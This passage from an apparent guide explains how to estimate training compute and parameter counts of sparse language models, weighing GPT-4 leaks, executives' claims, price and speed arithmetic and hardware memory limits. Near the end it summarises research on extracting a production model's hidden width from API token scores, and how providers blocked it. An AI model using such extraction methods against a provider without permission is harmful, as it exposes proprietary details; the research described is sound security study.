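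Developers often start from an existing model. They may train it further, as DeepSeek did to make R1, or convert a dense model into a sparse one by copying its feed-forward blocks to make the first experts. Each stage needs its own calculation, using the model's active parameter count at that stage. An estimate based only on R1's own chip-hours would miss about 95% of the compute used to produce it. Epoch AI's database therefore includes the compute of pretrained base models, although it records fine-tuning separately.

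What to include in the total depends on its purpose. The teacher belongs in an estimate of the compute needed to produce a model's abilities, but not in an estimate of the compute used for one training run. Laws have their own lists of what to count. The Commission's guidelines, for example, include the compute used to generate synthetic data that is later discarded, but not the compute used to train a teacher.

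### Making an estimate with a range

1. Find the active count that applies during training. Leave out the input embedding table and any n-gram tables, and use the average if the count varies by token. For DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, the right figure is presumably the 16 billion it uses when writing, because training asks for a prediction after every token.
2. Add up the tokens from every stage, counting repeats. One model in the Commission's guidelines read 61 billion tokens 164 times, which makes 10 trillion.
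3. Multiply by 6. This is the low end of the range.
4. Replace 6*N* with the developer's own FLOP per token if there is one. Otherwise add 5 to 25% for attention and prediction modules.
5. Add the later stages, and any synthetic data, teacher or earlier model that the question calls for. This gives the high end.
6. Calculate the compute separately from chip-hours, using the 16-bit peak without "sparsity" and a utilisation of 30 to 50%. If the two ranges don't overlap, look for the reason before publishing either.
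7. State the range and what it includes.

For DeepSeek-V3, the low estimate is 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Counting attention raises it to 3.7 × 10²⁴, the prediction module to 3.8 × 10²⁴, and the work after pretraining to about 4.0 × 10²⁴. The hardware method gives 2.8 to 4.7 × 10²⁴, which contains the whole range. These estimates are unusually precise, since even Epoch AI's best confidence label, for models with fully reported inputs, allows for an error of a factor of three either way.

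Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, the model underlying MAI-Thinking-1, has 34.7 billion active parameters and 962 billion in total. Microsoft AI trained it on 30 trillion tokens in the main phase and another 3.55 trillion in later phases, which puts the low end of the compute estimate at 7.0 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The synthetic-data and teacher terms are zero for the main phase because the company used no text from language models and no distillation. Adding up to 10% for attention puts the high end at 7.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Neither figure includes reinforcement learning.

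The hardware estimate for this model is higher than the estimate from its parameter count. *MAI-Thinking-1 技术报告阅读*, a set of Chinese reading notes on Microsoft's report, gives 51 hours of overhead for the main run and 90% productive time, which suggests the run took about 510 hours. On 8,192 GB200 chips, each with a 16-bit peak of about 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a utilisation of 30 to 50% would give 1.1 to 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The parameter count gives 6.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the same 30 trillion tokens, which implies a utilisation of about 17%.

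The parameter-based figure is more reliable. The notes report that utilisation rose from 18% to 22% on an early version of the system, so a value near 17% is plausible and the usual assumption is too high for this run. This is why Epoch AI prefers counting operations when the inputs are public. When a developer withholds them, the hardware method may be the only one available, and an error of this size would go unnoticed.

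### Signs that someone used total parameters

Published estimates don't always show their working, but a few checks will usually reveal this mistake:

- Divide the stated compute by 6 and by the number of tokens. The result should be close to the active count. For MAI-Base-1, a stated 1.9 × 10²⁶ FLOP would give about 950 billion, which is clearly the total.
- Calculate the utilisation it implies. The mistaken 6.0 × 10²⁵ for DeepSeek-V3 would need its chips to run at over six times their 16-bit peak.
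- Compare it with an independent estimate. If the two differ by roughly the sparsity ratio, one of them probably used the wrong count.
- Look at the tokens per parameter. DeepSeek-V3 has 400 per active parameter but 22 per total parameter, so a writer who says it follows the Chinchilla rule of about 20 has probably used the total. Microsoft AI counts by active parameters and gives 500 to 1,000 for its main runs.
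- Check the formula's wording. The Commission's guidelines define the parameter term in 6*PD* as the "total number of model parameters". That is correct for the dense models they apply it to, but a reader who copies the formula for a sparse model will get the wrong answer.

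## Weighing leaks and public remarks about closed models

Developers of closed models, which people can use only through a product or an API, usually don't publish active parameter counts or token counts. Outsiders have to rely on leaks, executives' remarks and numbers that writers copy from one another. The best-known of these claims is that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, has about 1.8 trillion parameters.

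The GPT-4 Technical Report describes the model as Transformer-style but doesn't give its size, hardware or training compute. OpenAI appears never to have confirmed or denied the leaked figures. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed an earlier rumour of 100 trillion parameters, but that doesn't support any particular smaller number.

### The GPT-4 leak

On June 20, 2023, the podcast Latent Space published an interview with George Hotz, founder of the self-driving company Comma.ai. Hotz said, without giving a source, that GPT-4 was an eight-way mixture model with "220 billion in each head". News sites soon printed the total as 1.76 trillion parameters, which is eight times 220 billion. Hotz also said that OpenAI had trained the same model eight times, which isn't how mixture-of-experts models usually work.

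Soumith Chintala, a co-founder of the software library PyTorch, wrote the same day that he "might have heard the same", according to The Decoder's *GPT-4 architecture, datasets, costs and more leaked* (2023). He added that people pass such information around but don't want to say it aloud. So the number was probably circulating before Hotz repeated it, but Chintala may have heard it from the same people as Hotz. Mikhail Parakhin, who led Microsoft's work on AI in Bing, had hinted at the design a day earlier, according to the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge. He was in a better position to know, because Bing used GPT-4.

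A much more detailed account followed on July 10. Patel and Wong (2023), in *GPT-4 Architecture, Infrastructure, Training Dataset, Costs, Vision, MoE*, wrote for the research firm SemiAnalysis that they had gathered their information "from many sources". The free part of the article says only that GPT-4 is sparse and has more than 1 trillion parameters. The detailed figures were for subscribers, but copies soon spread on Twitter and the text-sharing site Pastebin:

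| Quantity | Leaked figure |
|---|---|
| Total parameters | About 1.8 trillion |
| Experts | 16, with about 111 billion parameters each |
| Experts used per token | 2 |
| Shared attention parameters | About 55 billion |
| Active parameters | About 280 billion |
| Training tokens | About 13 trillion, counting repeats |
| Training compute | 2.15 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Hardware | About 25,000 A100 chips for 90 to 100 days, at 32 to 36% utilisation |

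Hotz gave eight experts and SemiAnalysis gave 16, but both may have been describing the same model. Sixteen experts of 111 billion parameters each make eight pairs of 222 billion. Someone who had heard "220 billion" and "eight" could easily have taken them to mean eight separate models.

That would also mean the two accounts share an origin, so they wouldn't count as two confirmations. In Latent Space's *The State of Silicon and the GPU Poors*, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis says he wrote about GPT-4's mixture of experts in January 2023, five months before Hotz's interview, and that few people noticed.

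### Do the leaked numbers fit together?

The leaked parameter counts are consistent with each other. Adding the shared parameters to all 16 experts gives 55 + 16 × 111 = 1,831 billion, which rounds to the leaked total. Adding them to two experts gives 55 + 2 × 111 = 277 billion, which rounds to the leaked active count.

The usual rule of 6 FLOP per active parameter per token gives the training compute:

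6 × 280 billion × 13 trillion = 2.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP

An A100 has a 16-bit peak of 312 trillion FLOP/s, so 25,000 of them could do at most 6.1 to 6.7 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 90 to 100 days. The run would therefore have needed 32 to 36% of the chips' peak, which is normal. Using the total of 1.8 trillion parameters by mistake gives 1.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, more than twice what the chips could have done at full speed.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the leaked numbers were probably calculated from the others. Multiplying 6 by 277 billion parameters and 13 trillion tokens gives 2.16 × 10²⁵, almost exactly the leaked compute, and dividing that by the chips' capacity gives the leaked utilisation. The leaked training cost of $63 million likewise works out at a little over $1 per chip-hour. Whoever compiled the figures may have known only the parameters, tokens, chips and days, and calculated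 the rest.

The remaining, looser test is whether those four inputs imply a believable utilisation. They do, but somewhat different inputs would too. Patel later spoke of 20,000 A100s for three months, which would put utilisation at about 45%, also within the usual range.

Patel and Wong also argue from speed. To write each token, a server has to read every active parameter from memory. By their estimate, eight H100s, NVIDIA's best chips at the time, couldn't run a dense model with a trillion parameters at 33 tokens per second, and the practical limit was around 300 billion feed-forward parameters. OpenAI was serving GPT-4 at human reading speed on older chips. So if GPT-4 has over a trillion parameters, it is almost certainly sparse, but the argument doesn't show that it has that many.

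The leaked total of 1.8 trillion parameters also excludes GPT-4's vision encoder, according to The Decoder, which reports that OpenAI trained the combined model on roughly another 2 trillion tokens. If that training used all 280 billion active parameters, it would add about 15% to the training compute.

### NVIDIA's 1.8-trillion-parameter model

Many people treat later remarks from the chipmaker NVIDIA as confirmation of GPT-4's leaked size. In March 2024, AIwire (2024) put GPT-4 at about 1.8 trillion parameters in its report on a keynote by Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. NVIDIA also uses a model called "GPT-MoE-1.8T" on its blog to show how fast its GB200 systems train large models.

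NVIDIA's engineers could well know the true size, since OpenAI trains its models on NVIDIA chips. But the label doesn't name GPT-4, and the leak had been public for eight months by the keynote. An engineer who wanted a realistic test model could have taken the dimensions from Pastebin. Huang also had a commercial reason to talk about huge models. In the same keynote he called for even larger ones, and for bigger chips to run them.

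NVIDIA's 2026 keynote slides included a "GPT-MoE" with 2 trillion parameters and context lengths that match those of GPT-5. The label doesn't identify a specific model, so some readers took this as a disclosure of GPT-5's size, while others thought it was the old GPT-4 benchmark with its parameter count rounded up.

GPT-4's total is probably about 1.8 trillion parameters, since many well-placed people repeated that figure and none of them is known to have disputed it. The active count has much less support because it comes only from SemiAnalysis, yet other estimates now depend on it. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of large training runs, puts GPT-4 at 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and uses that figure as a reference point for estimating the compute for xAI's Grok 3.

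### Two Microsoft papers that looked like leaks

*CodeFusion* (Singh, Cambronero and colleagues, October 2023) presented a small model for writing code and compared it with larger ones. It listed GPT-3.5 Turbo, a model behind ChatGPT, at 20 billion parameters. The paper came from researchers at Microsoft, OpenAI's main partner, so readers could easily take the figure for inside knowledge.

They posted the paper on October 26 and withdrew it four days later. On November 1, they added an explanation, calling the figure "inappropriately sourced conjecture". They had taken it from a single web article without citing it, and had no direct knowledge of the model's size. *Clearing up confusion*, a post on the site DEV Community, traces the link to a Forbes article published in February 2023, before OpenAI released GPT-3.5 Turbo. The paper is therefore no evidence for the 20 billion figure, though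 the figure could still be right.

The second paper, *MEDEC* (2024), tests how well models find errors in clinical notes. Its description of the models includes these sizes:

| Model | Size in *MEDEC* (billions) |
|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | About 175 |
| ChatGPT | About 175 |
| GPT-4 | About 1,760 |
| GPT-4o | About 200 |
| GPT-4o-mini | About 8 |
| o1-mini | About 100 |
| o1-preview | About 300 |

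Directly below the list, the researchers write that they took the estimates from public articles and "cannot vouch for their accuracy". A footnote links to five sources, including blogs and a newsletter. The figure for GPT-4 is just Hotz's 8 × 220 billion. The researchers still used the estimates to group models in their results, and they put Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash in the group with 100 to 300 billion parameters without giving a size for it.

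The warning got lost as people passed the numbers on. Kellogg (2025), in *Bluesky Thread*, presented them as "previously unknown model sizes" and an apparent accidental leak, although the attached screenshot included the disclaimer. *The LLM Parameter Lie*, a newsletter about the models of 2026, attributes the 300-billion-parameter figure for o1-preview to "Microsoft research estimates", but the figure came from blogs.

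Comparing the figures with others would have raised doubts even without the disclaimer. One Microsoft paper lists a ChatGPT model at 20 billion parameters and the other lists ChatGPT at 175 billion, which would be odd if both teams had inside information. *MEDEC* lists Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 175 billion, but Erdil (2024) had guessed around 400 billion two weeks earlier in *Frontier language models have become much smaller*.

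The agreement between Erdil and *MEDEC* on about 200 billion parameters for GPT-4o isn't independent support for the leak or for *MEDEC*. Erdil judged from speed and price that GPT-4o was about an eighth of GPT-4's size, and used the leaked figure of 1.8 trillion for GPT-4. If that figure were double the true size, Erdil's estimate for GPT-4o would be too high by the same factor. Erdil's claim that frontier models shrank after GPT-4 also relies on the leaked figure.

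Thompson (2026) then applied the estimate to a different model, quoting Erdil's sentence about GPT-4o as an outside check on his own figure of 200 billion parameters for o1. Thompson maintains a large table of model sizes, and his website is one of *MEDEC*'s five links.

### What executives have said

Executives can know the size of their own company's models, but they rarely say which parameter count they mean.

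| Statement | First-hand? | Total or active? |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, November 2025: Grok 3 and 4 use a 3-trillion-parameter model | Yes | Not stated, probably total |
| Musk, November 2025: Grok 5 has 6 trillion | Yes, but before release | Not stated, probably total |
| Musk, 2026: xAI is training models with 6 and 10 trillion | Yes, but unfinished | Not stated, probably total |
| Musk, 2026: Grok 4.20 has 500 billion | Yes | Reported as total |
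| Musk, 2026: Claude Sonnet has about 1 trillion and Opus about 5 trillion | No, a competitor's estimate | Not stated |
| Microsoft, June 2026: MAI-Thinking-1 has 35 billion active and 1 trillion total | Yes | Both |

The 10 trillion figure is probably a total count, judging by how much training the larger models would need if it were the active count. The Chinchilla rule of about 20 tokens per parameter would then call for 200 trillion tokens, compared with the 33 trillion that Thompson's table lists for DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Training on 200 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, about 26 times the estimate for Grok 3 in *Compute-intensive models*.

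A hurried reader can misread even a full disclosure. Willison (2026), a software developer who blogs about AI, first took Microsoft's figure of 35 billion active parameters for the total and was impressed that such a small model could compete with Claude Sonnet 4.6. Willison corrected the post after finding the 1-trillion total in Microsoft's technical paper. The mistake understated the memory the model needs by a factor of nearly 30.

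### Checking a claim: 3 trillion parameters for Grok 3

1. **Find the original speaker.** Thompson quotes Musk, who runs xAI and would know. This makes the claim stronger than anything public about GPT-4's size.
2. **Look for "total" or "active".** The quoted statement has neither word. Thompson's table files the number under total parameters and leaves the active count blank, which is the right way to record it.
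3. **Compare it with known compute.** *Compute-intensive models* estimates 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Grok 3, mainly from the size of xAI's cluster and the training time. If all 3 trillion parameters were active, that would mean about 26 trillion tokens, an ordinary amount. If the model had GPT-4's leaked sparsity ratio, it would have about 470 billion active parameters and would have needed 165 trillion tokens, which is hard to believe. So either Grok 3 is much less sparse than GPT-4, or the compute estimate is too high, or much of the compute went to something other than a single pass over text. The check doesn't settle which count Musk meant.
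4. **Count independent sources.** Thompson had estimated 3 trillion for both Grok 3 and Grok 4 before Musk spoke, and counts two matches. But he had assumed that Grok 4 used Grok 3's base model, so there was only one estimate to confirm. He also draws on rumours and private contacts at several labs, so his figure may not have been independent of what xAI's staff were saying.
5. **Ask what the speaker gains.** Musk made the remark while promoting Grok 5 as twice the size of its predecessors, and a large number helped. That is a reason to be more careful with the 6 trillion, which described a model xAI hadn't released, than with the 3 trillion, which described one already in use.

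## Estimating a closed model's size from price, speed and API outputs

Outsiders try to estimate a closed model's size from its published price and measured output speed, because both depend on how many parameters the company's chips have to handle. For sparse models, the result is usually a wide range, and it is closer to the total parameter count than to the active count.

### Reading the weights for every token

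A model can process all of a prompt's tokens in parallel, but each token of the answer depends on the ones before it and needs its own pass through the layers.

The chip has to fetch the weights from its main memory for each pass, because the fast memory next to its arithmetic units is too small to keep them. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, gives the example of Llama 2 70B, a dense model in which one layer takes up 1.75 GB. An H100 has 50 MB of fast memory. So the chip fetches a layer, uses it, discards it, and fetches it again for the next token. That gives a lower bound:

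time per token ≥ bytes read ÷ memory bandwidth

An H100 can read about 3.3 TB per second from its memory. A dense model with 70 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes up 70 GB, all of which must be read for each token, so one chip needs at least 21 milliseconds per token, or at most 47 tokens per second. Several chips can each hold part of the model and read in parallel, but they must exchange results several times in every layer. Erdil estimates that, with these delays, Llama 3 70B reaches at most 152 tokens per second, on 24 H100s. The chips' combined bandwidth alone would allow about 1,100.

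Because of the delays, the top speed of a dense model falls only with the square root of its size. Google's PaLM models fit this well. The versions with 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters took at least 4, 13 and 32 milliseconds per token. This relationship makes size hard to estimate from speed, because a 30% error in a dense model's top speed leads to an error of about 70% in its estimated size.

Fetching 70 GB for a single token also leaves the arithmetic units mostly idle, which is why providers serve many conversations in a batch. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Reiner Pope*, Pope, who runs the chip startup MatX and used to work on Google's chips, compares this to a train that leaves about every 20 milliseconds with whoever is on the platform. Without batching, the cost per token could be a thousand times higher. Dwarkesh Podcast's *The math behind how LLMs are trained and served* (2026) writes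 out Pope's two limits, of which the larger sets the time per step:

- arithmetic: batch size × active parameters ÷ the chips' arithmetic rate
- memory: (total parameters + batch size × stored attention data per conversation) ÷ bandwidth

Ignoring the attention data, compute time equals the time to load the weights at a batch of roughly 300 times the sparsity ratio. Pope's example assumes DeepSeek's models use 32 of 256 experts, which gives a ratio of 8 and a batch of about 2,400. But DeepSeek-V3 routes to only 8 of 256 experts and has 18 times as many total parameters as active ones, so the balance point is closer to 5,400 conversations. A very sparse model therefore needs many simultaneous users to get the full benefit of its small active parameter count.

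### How a batch hides the active count

Pope's memory limit uses the total parameter count, which is right for large batches. In small ones, some experts go unused. The earlier estimate for 16 Mixtral users is one case of a general formula. If the router spreads tokens evenly and independently, picking *k* of *E* experts for each, then for a batch of *B* tokens:

expected share of experts read = 1 − (1 − *k*/*E*)^*B*

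Erdil uses this formula, and *Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts Models* (2026) credits the same result to a 2025 paper by Huang and colleagues. The table applies the formula to DeepSeek-V3 and adds the 16 billion parameters that every token uses. The last column is the lower bound on time for 16 H100s with 8-bit weights.

| Tokens in the batch | Share of experts read | Parameters read (billions) | Minimum time per step (ms) |
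|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 37 | 0.7 |
| 16 | 40% | 277 | 5.2 |
| 64 | 87% | 584 | 11.1 |
| 256 | Nearly 100% | 670 | 12.7 |

When DeepSeek-V3 serves one user, it reads as few parameters from memory as a dense 37-billion-parameter model, but when it serves 64 users at once it reads most of its 671 billion. An outsider timing the API can measure the speed but doesn't know the batch size.

Real routers depart from the formula because neighbouring tokens tend to use the same experts. *XShare* (2026) found that their overlap was often two to three times larger than for unrelated tokens. This matters most with speculative decoding, in which the model checks several drafted tokens in one pass. Drafting 3 tokens for each of 8 conversations increases the batch from 8 tokens to 32, which by the formula raises the share of experts read from 22% to 64% in a model like DeepSeek-V3. The measured increase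 is usually smaller. When Mixtral checks eight tokens at once, even routing predicts about 3.5 times as much reading as for one token, but *Utility-Driven Speculative Decoding for Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) reports about 3 times on a mathematics task.

Bytes read don't fully determine speed at the smallest batch sizes either. *Why Speculative Decoding Works Better Than Predicted on Sparse MoE Models* (2026) compares the time of an ordinary step with that of a step that checks several guesses, and expresses the ratio as an efficiency of at most about 1. Estimates that counted only the bytes read made the checking step too slow for every model. The error in the ratio was 0.06 for Mixtral, which has large experts, and 0.37 for Qwen3-235B, which has small experts, as most recent designs do.

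### A sparse model's size in serving costs

Epoch AI has tried to sum up these effects in one number, the size of the dense model that would be about as expensive to serve. (This is a different quantity from the dense-equivalent size discussed earlier, which is about quality.) Its example is GPT-4, with the leaked dimensions. Different costs correspond to different dense models:

| Cost | Dense model with the same cost (billions of parameters) |
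|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 275 |
| Reading the weights | 1,800 |
| Number of layers to pass through in turn | 400 |
| Moving data between chips | 635 |

Arithmetic dominates the cost when the provider serves slowly with large batches, or when the model processes prompts. In both cases, GPT-4 costs as much to run as a dense model with 275 billion parameters. Arithmetic hardly matters when the provider generates short conversations quickly. Epoch AI then takes a geometric mean in which reading the weights counts for half and the last two rows count for a quarter each. The result is about 950 billion parameters, a little over half of GPT-4's total.

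Epoch AI's rule of thumb is that, for fast text generation at short contexts, an 8x sparse model costs about as much to run as a dense model with half as many total parameters, and a 4x sparse model about as much as a dense model with 65% as many. It concludes that outsiders can learn more from a model's speed about its total parameters than about its active ones.

The weights in the mean are a judgement, and the rule covers models that are much less sparse than most of today's. SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures* lists Meta's Muse Spark 1.3, released in October 2026, at 816 billion total and 42 billion active parameters, a ratio of 19, and DeepSeek's V4-Pro has a ratio of 33. Epoch AI's general formula divides the total by *E*^0.44 ÷ *k*^0.63. For DeepSeek-V3, which has 256 routed experts (*E*) and selects 8 (*k*), this gives a dense model of about 217 billion parameters, or a third of the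 total, but it extrapolates far beyond the cases the formula is based on.

Erdil's later, more detailed model shows that speed is of little use for estimating size without the other numbers. It calculates the combination of speed and cost that customers would probably prefer, assuming H100s at $2 an hour and speculative decoding.

| Model | Total (billions) | Active (billions) | Bits per weight | Tokens per second | Cost per million tokens |
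|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 70 | 70 | 8 | 107 | $0.27 |
| Mixtral 8x22B | 141 | 39 | 16 | 128 | $0.54 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 | 405 | 8 | 61 | $1.31 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 671 | 37 | 8 | 116 | $1.10 |
| GPT-4, as leaked | 1,800 | 280 | 16 | 61 | $4.53 |

In this table, DeepSeek-V3 is slightly faster than a dense model with a tenth of its parameters. GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B run at the same speed, though GPT-4 has more than four times as many parameters. Their costs differ, and here cost tracks total size more closely than speed does. But outsiders see prices, which also include a profit margin.

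### From a price and a speed to a range

Claude Opus 4.5 is a convenient example. The testing company Artificial Analysis measured it at 54.1 tokens per second through Amazon, 51.4 through Microsoft's Azure and 49.6 through Anthropic itself. The weights are presumably the same everywhere, so even the raw speed depends partly on the provider. Anthropic charged $25 per million output tokens. Suppose the provider runs the model on H100s:

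1. **Turn the price into chips.** At 50 tokens per second, a conversation brings in $4.50 an hour. If serving costs a third of the price, that leaves $1.50, enough to rent three quarters of an H100 at $2 an hour.
2. **Multiply by the batch size.** With 64 conversations in a batch, the provider can afford 48 chips.
3. **Find the time for reading.** Each step takes 20 milliseconds without speculative decoding. Suppose half of that goes to reading weights and the rest to communication and attention data.
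4. **Turn the time into bytes.** Erdil assumes that chips sustain 75% of their peak bandwidth, or about 2.5 TB per second for an H100. In 10 milliseconds, 48 of them read 1.2 TB.
5. **Turn the bytes into parameters.** At 8 bits each, that is 1.2 trillion parameters. If the model has 256 experts and uses 8, a batch of 64 reads 87% of them, so the total is about 1.4 trillion.

Every step but the last multiplication contains a guess. Changing one at a time gives:

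| Assumption | Low case | Total (trillions) | High case | Total (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serving cost as a share of price | 20% | 0.8 | 50% | 2.1 |
| Conversations in a batch | 16 | 0.7 | 256 | 4.8 |
| Number format | 16 bits | 0.7 | 4 bits | 2.7 |
| Chip | A100 at $1.50 an hour | 1.1 | Twice the bandwidth per dollar | 2.7 |
| Speculative decoding | None | 1.4 | Triples the speed | 3.6 |

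If the errors are independent, the combined range is roughly 0.5 to 9 trillion parameters. Elon Musk's figure of about 5 trillion for Opus falls within that range, but so does 0.5 trillion.

An outsider who ignores speculative decoding will underestimate the model's size. The technique gives the provider several tokens from each step, so each step can take longer and read more data than the measured speed suggests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a speed-up of 1.9 to 3.0 times from a draft model with only 1.93 billion parameters. Erdil argues that providers who don't use the technique would struggle to compete, so "none" is probably the least realistic entry in the table. The assumed bandwidth may also be too high, since real systems reach only 20 to 50% of their theoretical throughput, according to *Inference Arithmetic*.

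Speed cancels out of the calculation. At the same price per token, doubling a model's speed doubles the revenue per hour, which pays for twice as many chips, but those chips have half the time to read the weights. Speed helps only by limiting the batch size a provider could plausibly run. Some companies sell a "fast mode" of the same model, at 2.5 times the speed for 6 times the price in the Dwarkesh Podcast example. With the batch size held fixed, the method would estimate the fast version to be six times as large. Pope attributes the difference mainly to smaller batches.

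Input prices should reflect the active parameter count, since processing prompts is mostly arithmetic, but they don't narrow it much for Opus 4.5. Anthropic charged $5 per million input tokens. If a third of that went to H100s running at 70% of their 8-bit peak, it would pay for enough compute to run about 2 trillion active parameters. That is more than the central estimate of the model's total parameters, so either compute must take less than a third of the input price or the total must be larger than estimated.

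Comparing two models from one company requires less guesswork, because the margin and the chips may be similar. In December 2024, Erdil compared GPT-4o, which cost $10 per million output tokens and generated 100 to 150 tokens per second, with GPT-4 Turbo, which cost $30 and generated at most 55. Assuming H200s at $3 an hour, Erdil estimated that GPT-4o was an eighth of GPT-4's size, with a possible error of a factor of 2. That range seems too narrow, because OpenAI could have changed the number format, the batch size and the use of speculative decoding between the two models, and any one of these can shift the answer by a factor of 2.

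Price alone gives much worse estimates. *Estimating the Scale of Closed-Source Large Language Models from API Pricing*, by Premoli, Foà and Bertolotti, fits a curve to the input prices and sizes of models with known parameter counts. The correlation was 0.45 overall and 0.80 for models from 2026. The curve puts Claude Opus 4.6 between 14 and 150 trillion parameters and GPT-5.2 Pro at 144,560 trillion. At 4 bits per parameter, a model of that size would fill the memory of about 250,000 of NVIDIA's Rubin chips.

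The paper says the GPT-5.2 Pro figure is likely inaccurate because the data lacks similarly expensive models. The shape of the fitted curve also matters, since price rises slowly with size and estimating size from price therefore magnifies every price difference. GPT-5.2 Pro costs 12 times as much as GPT-5.2 and is estimated to be about 1,900 times as large.

Competition also changes prices, even when model size stays the same. Willison (2026) notes that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 both cost $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and that both companies cut the price by 20% from the previous version. It is unlikely that the two models are the same size and also shrank by the same fraction, so the matching prices probably reflect competition.

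Timing short prompts reduces one source of error in this method, because at long contexts the chips spend much of their time on attention. Epoch AI found that response times grow with context very differently for Claude and GPT models, probably because their attention designs differ.

### What fits in linked memory

Another approach is to estimate how large a model the available hardware could serve well. Experts on different chips have to exchange tokens in every layer, so providers prefer to keep the experts within one group of chips with fast links. NVIDIA's H100 servers link 8 chips with 640 GB of memory in total, and its Blackwell racks link 72 chips. According to Pope, connections between racks are typically about eight times slower than those within a rack. In Pope's summary, the cost of arithmetic limits a model's active parameters, and the size of the linked group limits its total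 parameters.

Vladimir Nesov, who writes online about AI hardware, has turned this into a yearly limit on parameter count. He assumes that weights, at 4 bits per parameter, take up half the memory and attention data the other half, so one terabyte of memory allows one trillion parameters. A provider can also split the layers across several systems, but each token then has to pass through them in turn, which takes time.

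Nesov sets a theoretical ceiling of 80 tokens per second and assumes that speculative decoding triples the speed, so one pass through the whole chain can take at most 37.5 milliseconds. Reading the weights takes each system half as long as a full memory read, which adds up to *N*/2 full reads for a chain of *N* systems. Reading the attention data adds half a full read across the whole chain, because each system reads only the part for the conversations passing through it. Together, these (*N* + 1)/2 full reads have to fit into 37.5 milliseconds.

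| Year | Linked system | Memory (TB) | Full read (ms) | Systems in the chain | Limit on total parameters (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 8 H100s | 0.64 | 20 | 2 | 1.3 |
| 2024 | 8 H200s | 1.1 | 30 | 1 | 1.1 |
| 2025 | GB200 rack | 14 | 24 | 2 | 27 |
| 2026 | GB300 rack | 20 | 36 | 1 | 20 |
| 2027 | Rubin rack | 20 | 13 | 4 | 83 |
| 2028 | Rubin Ultra rack | 110 | 13 | 4 | 442 |

Each year listed is about one year after a system's release, which gives companies time to install enough of them. The limit falls from 2025 to 2026 because the GB300 has more memory at the same bandwidth, so reading all of it takes longer and the chain gets shorter. Nesov expects the largest models from 2025 on to stay well below the limit, at around 10 trillion parameters in 2026, because training compute will limit their size first.

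The jump between 2024 and 2025 is the most useful part of the argument because it could explain why companies may have limited total size for two years after GPT-4 and then stopped doing so. Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, suggested this explanation to Pope, who agreed that larger linked groups are "a huge unlock" but found it hard to separate their effect from that of better model designs and training data.

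There are good objections to treating the table as a guide to actual models:

- **The limits are soft.** DeepSeek-V3 at 8 bits doesn't fit into an 8-chip H100 server, and DeepSeek serves it anyway by spreading the experts over many servers. Nesov accepts this, but argues that it gets less efficient as active parameters grow, because the chips have to send more data for each token.
- **GPT-4 breaks the limit.** Its leaked total of 1.8 trillion is above the 1.3 trillion for 2023. Nesov's answer is that speed mattered less before models wrote long chains of reasoning. That is reasonable, but it means the limit depends on what a company thinks its customers will tolerate.
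- **Google is different.** Its own chips have long come in much larger linked groups, so a timeline based on NVIDIA's hardware doesn't apply to Gemini.
- **Companies own a mix of chips.** Nesov has argued that a flagship model has to run on the older servers too, since a company can't predict demand. A critic replied that OpenAI could have designed GPT-5 for Blackwell and used its older chips for research and smaller models.
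- **The number format is uncertain.** Serving at 8 bits instead of 4 halves every limit.

Estimates made this way have also varied widely. One from 2025 put GPT-5 at 1 to 2 trillion total parameters, and one from 2026 put it at 300 to 900 billion. The later estimate was based partly on the assumption that the model had to fit on older servers and partly on a comparison of its quality with Chinese open-weight models. The critic used much the same hardware facts but preferred 2 trillion. A memory limit is most useful for rejecting size claims that are far too high for the hardware of the time.

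### Width from an API

In 2024, two research teams showed how to find a model's exact width from the responses of some APIs. The model's output matrix may produce 100,000 token scores, but it calculates them all from a list of numbers as long as the model's width, usually a few thousand, so the scores can't all vary independently. With enough responses that contain score information, a researcher can work out the width by calculating how many independent numbers are needed to produce the scores.

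*Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (Carlini, Paleka and colleagues, 2024) tested this on five OpenAI models with the company's permission. It reports widths of 1,024 for ada, 2,048 for babbage and 1,536 for babbage-002. It also recovered the widths of two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld them at OpenAI's request. OpenAI confirmed all five widths, which makes them far stronger evidence than any estimate from price. *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information* (Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, 2024) independently estimated GPT-3.5 Turbo's width at about 4,096.

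OpenAI and Google then changed their APIs to block the method or make it more expensive. The method needs detailed information about token scores, or control over them, so a provider can stop it by restricting that access. A provider could also mislead outsiders about a model's width. Carlini and colleagues modified GPT-2, which is 768 wide, so that it appeared to be 1,024 wide.

Knowing a model's width isn't enough to determine its total parameter count. Carlini and colleagues say only that the two are "often correlated". The list of numbers that reaches the output matrix is the same length whether a layer has one expert or 256, because the layer adds its experts' outputs together. Mistral 7B has 7.2 billion parameters and Mixtral 8x7B has 46.7 billion, but both have a width of 4,096, which is also the estimate for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

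The width helps to test other claims. The withdrawn Microsoft paper listed GPT-3.5 Turbo at 20 billion parameters. A dense model of that size with a width of 4,096 and ordinary proportions would need about 100 layers, compared with 32 in Mistral 7B. So if the width is right, the model was probably either much smaller than 20 billion parameters or sparse. A sparse model of that width could have almost any total parameter count.

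Later work has revealed structure deeper in the model, but not the experts. *The Geometry of Last-Layer Model Stealing* (2026) shows that score information can also reveal a narrow bottleneck just below the last layer. When there is such a bottleneck, the measured width overstates how much information reaches the output. Carlini and colleagues saw no obvious way to extend their method past a single layer.

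## Estimating a closed model's size from the facts it remembers

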